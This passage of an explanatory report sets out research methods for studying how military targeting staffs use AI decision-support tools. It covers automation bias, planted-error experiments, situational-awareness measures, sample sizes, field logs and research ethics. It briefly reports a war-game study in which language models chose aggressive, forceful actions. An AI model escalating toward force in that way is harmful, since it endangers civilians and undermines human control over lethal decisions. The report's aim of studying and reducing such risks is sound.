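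The same design can measure omission errors, which the aircraft experiments could not. Suppose a video contains 20 launchers and the tool flags 18. Analysts with the tool find those 18 and neither of the others. Without it, they find 14, including one of the two that the tool missed. The tool has raised the total but led analysts to miss a launcher they would otherwise have found. Researchers should report both results, because the total alone would hide the omission error and the result for unflagged launchers alone would make a useful tool look harmful.

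Researchers should also vary how people and software share the work. *A New Test Evaluation Regime Human AI Systems* (Singh, 2025) describes a test bed for dealing with improvised explosive devices. Changing only the human's role significantly changed the results, although the technical performance stayed the same. In one arrangement, a trust threshold fell after each correct AI decision and rose by 20 per cent after an encounter with a bomb. Real officers are unlikely to adjust their trust so predictably, so a staff would have to test any promising arrangement with its own people.

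### Freezing a simulation to measure awareness

The best-supported way to measure situational awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers pause a simulation, hide the displays and ask questions that have a right answer. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, for example, people in a flight simulator answered 38 questions over six pauses of up to five minutes each. They turned away from the flight displays to write their answers and scored one point for each correct answer.

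In the hunt for the missile launcher, researchers might test operators' perception by asking how many vehicles are in the northern valley, their understanding by asking which detections come from the same truck, and their projection by asking where the bus will be when the missile arrives. They should also ask about the tool, including which valleys no sensor has searched that day and how old the newest evidence in a file is. The National Academies want research on people's awareness of AI systems to cover the validity of the underlying data and how well a system communicates its confidence.

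Good questions take time to prepare, because researchers first have to interview experts about what each role needs to know. The questions can also change behaviour: if officers were asked for the date of an image during one freeze, they would probably look for dates for the rest of the session. The method also tests memory, so an officer who has not memorised the date gets no credit, even if they can find it on the screen in two seconds.

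Green and colleagues point out that a high score doesn't guarantee a good decision. An officer may know that a file is old and approve the strike anyway, as commanders reportedly did before Minab.

Researchers cannot pause a real operation to question officers about what is happening. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* describes an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, in which researchers ask questions while the work continues, though answering them still takes attention from the job. Asking officers to rate their own awareness afterwards is easier, but someone with a false picture of the situation may feel well informed. Green and colleagues report that scores on a popular rating scale predict mission performance only weakly.

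A whole staff's awareness is harder to measure than one person's. Everyone on a staff can agree that a school is a naval storehouse and be wrong, so researchers have to compare each person's answers with the facts as well as with colleagues' answers. The National Academies use a definition under which a team has good awareness only if each member knows what their own job requires. A staff would fail that test if an analyst knew about the school's new wall but the commander, who needed to know, did not. Other researchers treat awareness as a property of the whole system of people and tools, so they would examine why the analyst's note never reached the target database.

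*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 systematic reviews covering 38 measurement tools. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) had the most evidence that it measures what it should, though users found it awkward. But researchers had used 26 of the 38 tools with healthcare workers and only nine with pilots, and mostly in simulations. An older review, Salmon et al.'s *Situation awareness measurement*, found no valid and reliable technique for military command-and-control settings. Green and colleagues say that American operational tests, usually the last before a system enters service, measure awareness inconsistently and rarely use objective measures. SAGAT is still the best place to start, but researchers would need to write questions specific to a targeting staff's work and check that the scores predict the staff's decisions.

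### Whole staffs and longer periods

Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the military, and mid- or late-career officers. Experience could help or hurt. According to Green and colleagues, experts find and interpret relevant information faster than novices but can miss information that contradicts their expectations.

Kahn and colleagues also suggest team experiments to separate operators' bias from the effect of procedures that tell them to trust a tool. Researchers could order some teams to check every nomination fully and others to check only briefly. Half the teams in each group would first see 50 correct nominations in a row, while the other half would see several mistakes among their first 50. If teams ordered to check fully still checked less after the unbroken run, that would be clearer evidence of automation bias than the accounts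 from Gaza.

To study a chain of command, researchers could plant one outdated record and follow it from the analyst to the lawyer and the commander. They would note who opened the evidence, who voiced a doubt and who stopped the attack. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, experts wanted test beds for teams of six to 12, realistic enough for the results to carry over to the field. Such studies need many participants because each team supplies only one independent result. Fifty teams of eight, for example, would require 400 people.

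Researchers could study the effects of sensor tasking more cheaply in a simulated campaign, where they know how many trucks pass through each valley. One group of collection managers would follow the software's suggestions, and another would send one flight in ten to a valley chosen at random. A force could also try this in the field. The random flights would find less on average, but they would show how much activity the software's usual choices overlook.

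Deskilling takes months to appear. An armed force that introduces a tool to one unit after another could test every unit on raw imagery, without the tool, every three months. If scores fell only in the units that already had the tool, it would be the likely cause. Some of those units could also practise by hand each month, to show whether this prevents the loss. Analysts change posts often, so researchers would have to follow individuals as well as units.

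Better ways to measure the quality of language models' plans are appearing. *MA-Bench* (2026) provides planning packets like those a military staff receives, with experts' criteria for grading a model's plan. But a model's score doesn't show what officers will do with its plan. The results of testing models without people can also depend heavily on the scenario. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, 15 of the 30 actions open to the models involved physical force, which the paper says may have encouraged aggression.

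Researchers could give such packets to teams of officers, some with a model and some without, and plant a false statement in the model's summary. Graders who did not know which teams had used the model would grade the plans and check whether the false statement appeared in them. A day later, the officers would have to defend their plans without notes. Comparing plans across teams would show whether using the same model makes plans more alike.

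The form of the help also matters, so experiments could give some teams a finished plan from the model and others only a list of constraints. The National Academies cite an experiment by Friesen and colleagues (2021) in which helicopter pilots tended to follow a single suggested route even when better ones existed. The pilots chose the best route more often when the display showed the constraints and several options.

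### How many wrong recommendations does an experiment need?

The West Point cadets followed 8.3 per cent of wrong recommendations, and the civilians 18.2 per cent. Suppose researchers want to detect a gap of that size between two other groups. They accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80 per cent chance, called the power, of detecting a real one. A standard approximation gives the number of wrong recommendations that each group has to see:

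n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.182 and p₂ is 0.083. The bell curve values for the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent power are 1.96 and 0.84. The result is 7.84 × 0.225 / 0.0098, or about 180.

Only wrong recommendations count towards the 180, so if the tool errs in 5 per cent of cases, each group has to work through about 3,600 cases. Detecting smaller effects takes far more cases. To show that training had halved the cadets' rate, from 8.3 to 4.15 per cent, each group would have to see about 530 wrong recommendations, or more than 10,000 cases at the same error rate.

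The total of 180 also depends on every answer being independent. In practice, someone who trusts one wrong recommendation is more likely to trust the next, so ten answers from one person give less information than one answer each from ten people. To allow for this, researchers multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong recommendations each person sees and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers. The table is based on assumed values of 0.2 for ρ and two minutes per case.

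| Tool's error rate | Wrong recommendations per person | People per group | Cases per group | Hours of work per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 180 | 3,600 | 120 |
| 5% | 10 | 51 | 10,200 | 340 |
| 50% | 10 | 51 | 1,020 | 34 |

Planting errors in half the cases cuts the work to a tenth for the same 51 people. But people behave differently with a tool that is often wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An experiment with many planted errors is therefore likely to make a good tool look safer than it is.

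Showing each officer 19 correct recommendations and one wrong one is more realistic than using a higher error rate, but finding 180 experienced targeting officers for each group would be very difficult. As a compromise, researchers could assign officers to error rates of 5, 20 or 50 per cent, measure how much the rate changes their behaviour, and use that measurement to correct the results of smaller experiments that show errors more often.

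An armed force could also test operators by planting errors in their daily work, as airports test screeners by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. A fake target in a live system could lead to a real attack, so the force would have to use a separate copy of the system with no connection to weapons. Planted errors can imitate only failures that someone has already thought of, and the ICRC warns that machine learning can fail in ways that testers can't anticipate. This is one reason to collect data from real operations.

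### What field logs would have to record

For each recommendation, a useful log would record the tool's advice and confidence, the software version and the age of the evidence. It would also show what the officer had on screen, which sources they opened, how long they spent, what they decided and why. Later, someone would add what the target turned out to be. The National Academies recommend logging performance failures throughout a system's life. They also want test beds that can repeat tests with people whenever the software changes meaningfully or conditions change.

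Each item can mislead by itself. A file may stay open for 20 minutes while the officer talks on the phone, and an officer who has to pick a reason from a menu may choose whichever is quickest. A low rate of overrides could mean that the tool is accurate or that nobody is checking it. An audit would help to show which. If it found that 10 per cent of recommendations were wrong, and officers had overridden 2 per cent of all recommendations, they would have caught at most a fifth of the errors.

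Outcomes are the hardest part to study. Forces usually look for the results of attacks they carried out, so they may never learn whether a rejected target was real. Even after an attack, an image of a collapsed building can show that the weapon worked but not that the building was a lawful target. Reviewers who did not know the officer's decision could investigate a random sample of approved and rejected targets, using local listings, witnesses and other evidence from outside the military's files.

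Before a tool enters service, a staff could run it for a month and record its advice without showing it to anyone. This would show how the staff decide without the advice, which becomes hard to establish once they depend on the tool.

### Secrecy and the ethics of the research

Armed forces keep most of this material secret, sometimes for good reason, since a list of a tool's failures would help an enemy evade the tool. But Nadibaidze and colleagues found that it is difficult to identify a decision-support system's role in a particular use of force without privileged access. A military that studies its own logs has that access, but it also has an interest in a favourable result.

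As a compromise, independent researchers with security clearances could analyse the logs in a secure facility and publish error rates without images or locations. They could register their questions and measures publicly beforehand, so that outsiders would notice if the results never appeared. An office outside the command under study should decide what has to stay secret, because the command could otherwise block embarrassing findings.

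Researchers can't ethically assign some staffs to check real strikes less carefully, because the people who might die have not agreed to take part and can't withdraw. If a new safeguard is introduced in stages, researchers can compare the headquarters that have it with those still waiting. This is easier to defend if the force can't give the safeguard to every headquarters at once and no staff loses an existing check. Simulations avoid the danger, but participants know nobody will die and may decide differently as a result.

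Researchers should protect the officers they study. A junior officer may not feel free to refuse a study that a superior supports, and an officer who admits to wrongly approving a target could lose their career. Researchers should promise only as much confidentiality as they can keep, since they may have to give investigators evidence of a possible war crime. They should also be careful about measuring only officers' trust in the AI, because a force could use the results to make officers approve targets faster without improving their decisions.

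### Four research agendas

The National Academies' 2022 report, written with the US Air Force in mind, sets out 57 research objectives. The National Academies sort the objectives into work for years 1–5, 6–10 and 11–15, but say they can't fully prioritise them because all are important.

*Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming for the U.S. Navy* (Wong, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop at which 23 scientists and sailors chose five research priorities. The two most immediate are measures of how well people and AI work together, and test beds for studying human-AI teams. The next is the division of tasks between people and AI. The long-term priorities are AI that is aware of its human teammates, and multidisciplinary groups to develop human-AI teams.

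The Navy was right to start with measures and test beds, because most experiments on whole staffs depend on them. *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams* notes that many developers use their own test plans and measures, which makes their findings hard to compare. But the five priorities don't include deskilling or the effects of sensor tasking, and a staff could lose skills for years before anyone measured the loss.

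The ICRC starts from the law of war and wants users to have enough time to deliberate and to be able to understand a system's output, challenge it and check it against another source. Nadibaidze and colleagues at the University of Southern Denmark ask what error rates militaries are willing to accept and which tasks people should never delegate. They recommend regular audits of the quality of human involvement. They think a general limit on the pace of targeting may be unrealistic, but want limits in populated areas.

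All four agendas propose studying the person and the software together, and the National Academies and the Danish group both want testing to continue after a system enters service. The agendas differ mainly in what they count as success. Suppose a tool lets a staff approve 100 targets a day instead of ten, with one approval in ten wrong in both cases. A measure of team efficiency would show a large improvement, but the number of wrong approvals would rise from one a day to ten. Researchers should therefore report the number of errors as well as the error rate, and how long officers had to consider each target.

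Some current programmes cover parts of these agendas. The Danish group's HuMach project studies human-machine interaction in military uses of AI and runs until July 2028. The group's AutoPractices project, on sustaining human agency, was due to end in December 2025. The US Air Force could learn much more from its DASH experiments by planting errors in the tools' output and publishing how often the battle managers accepted them.
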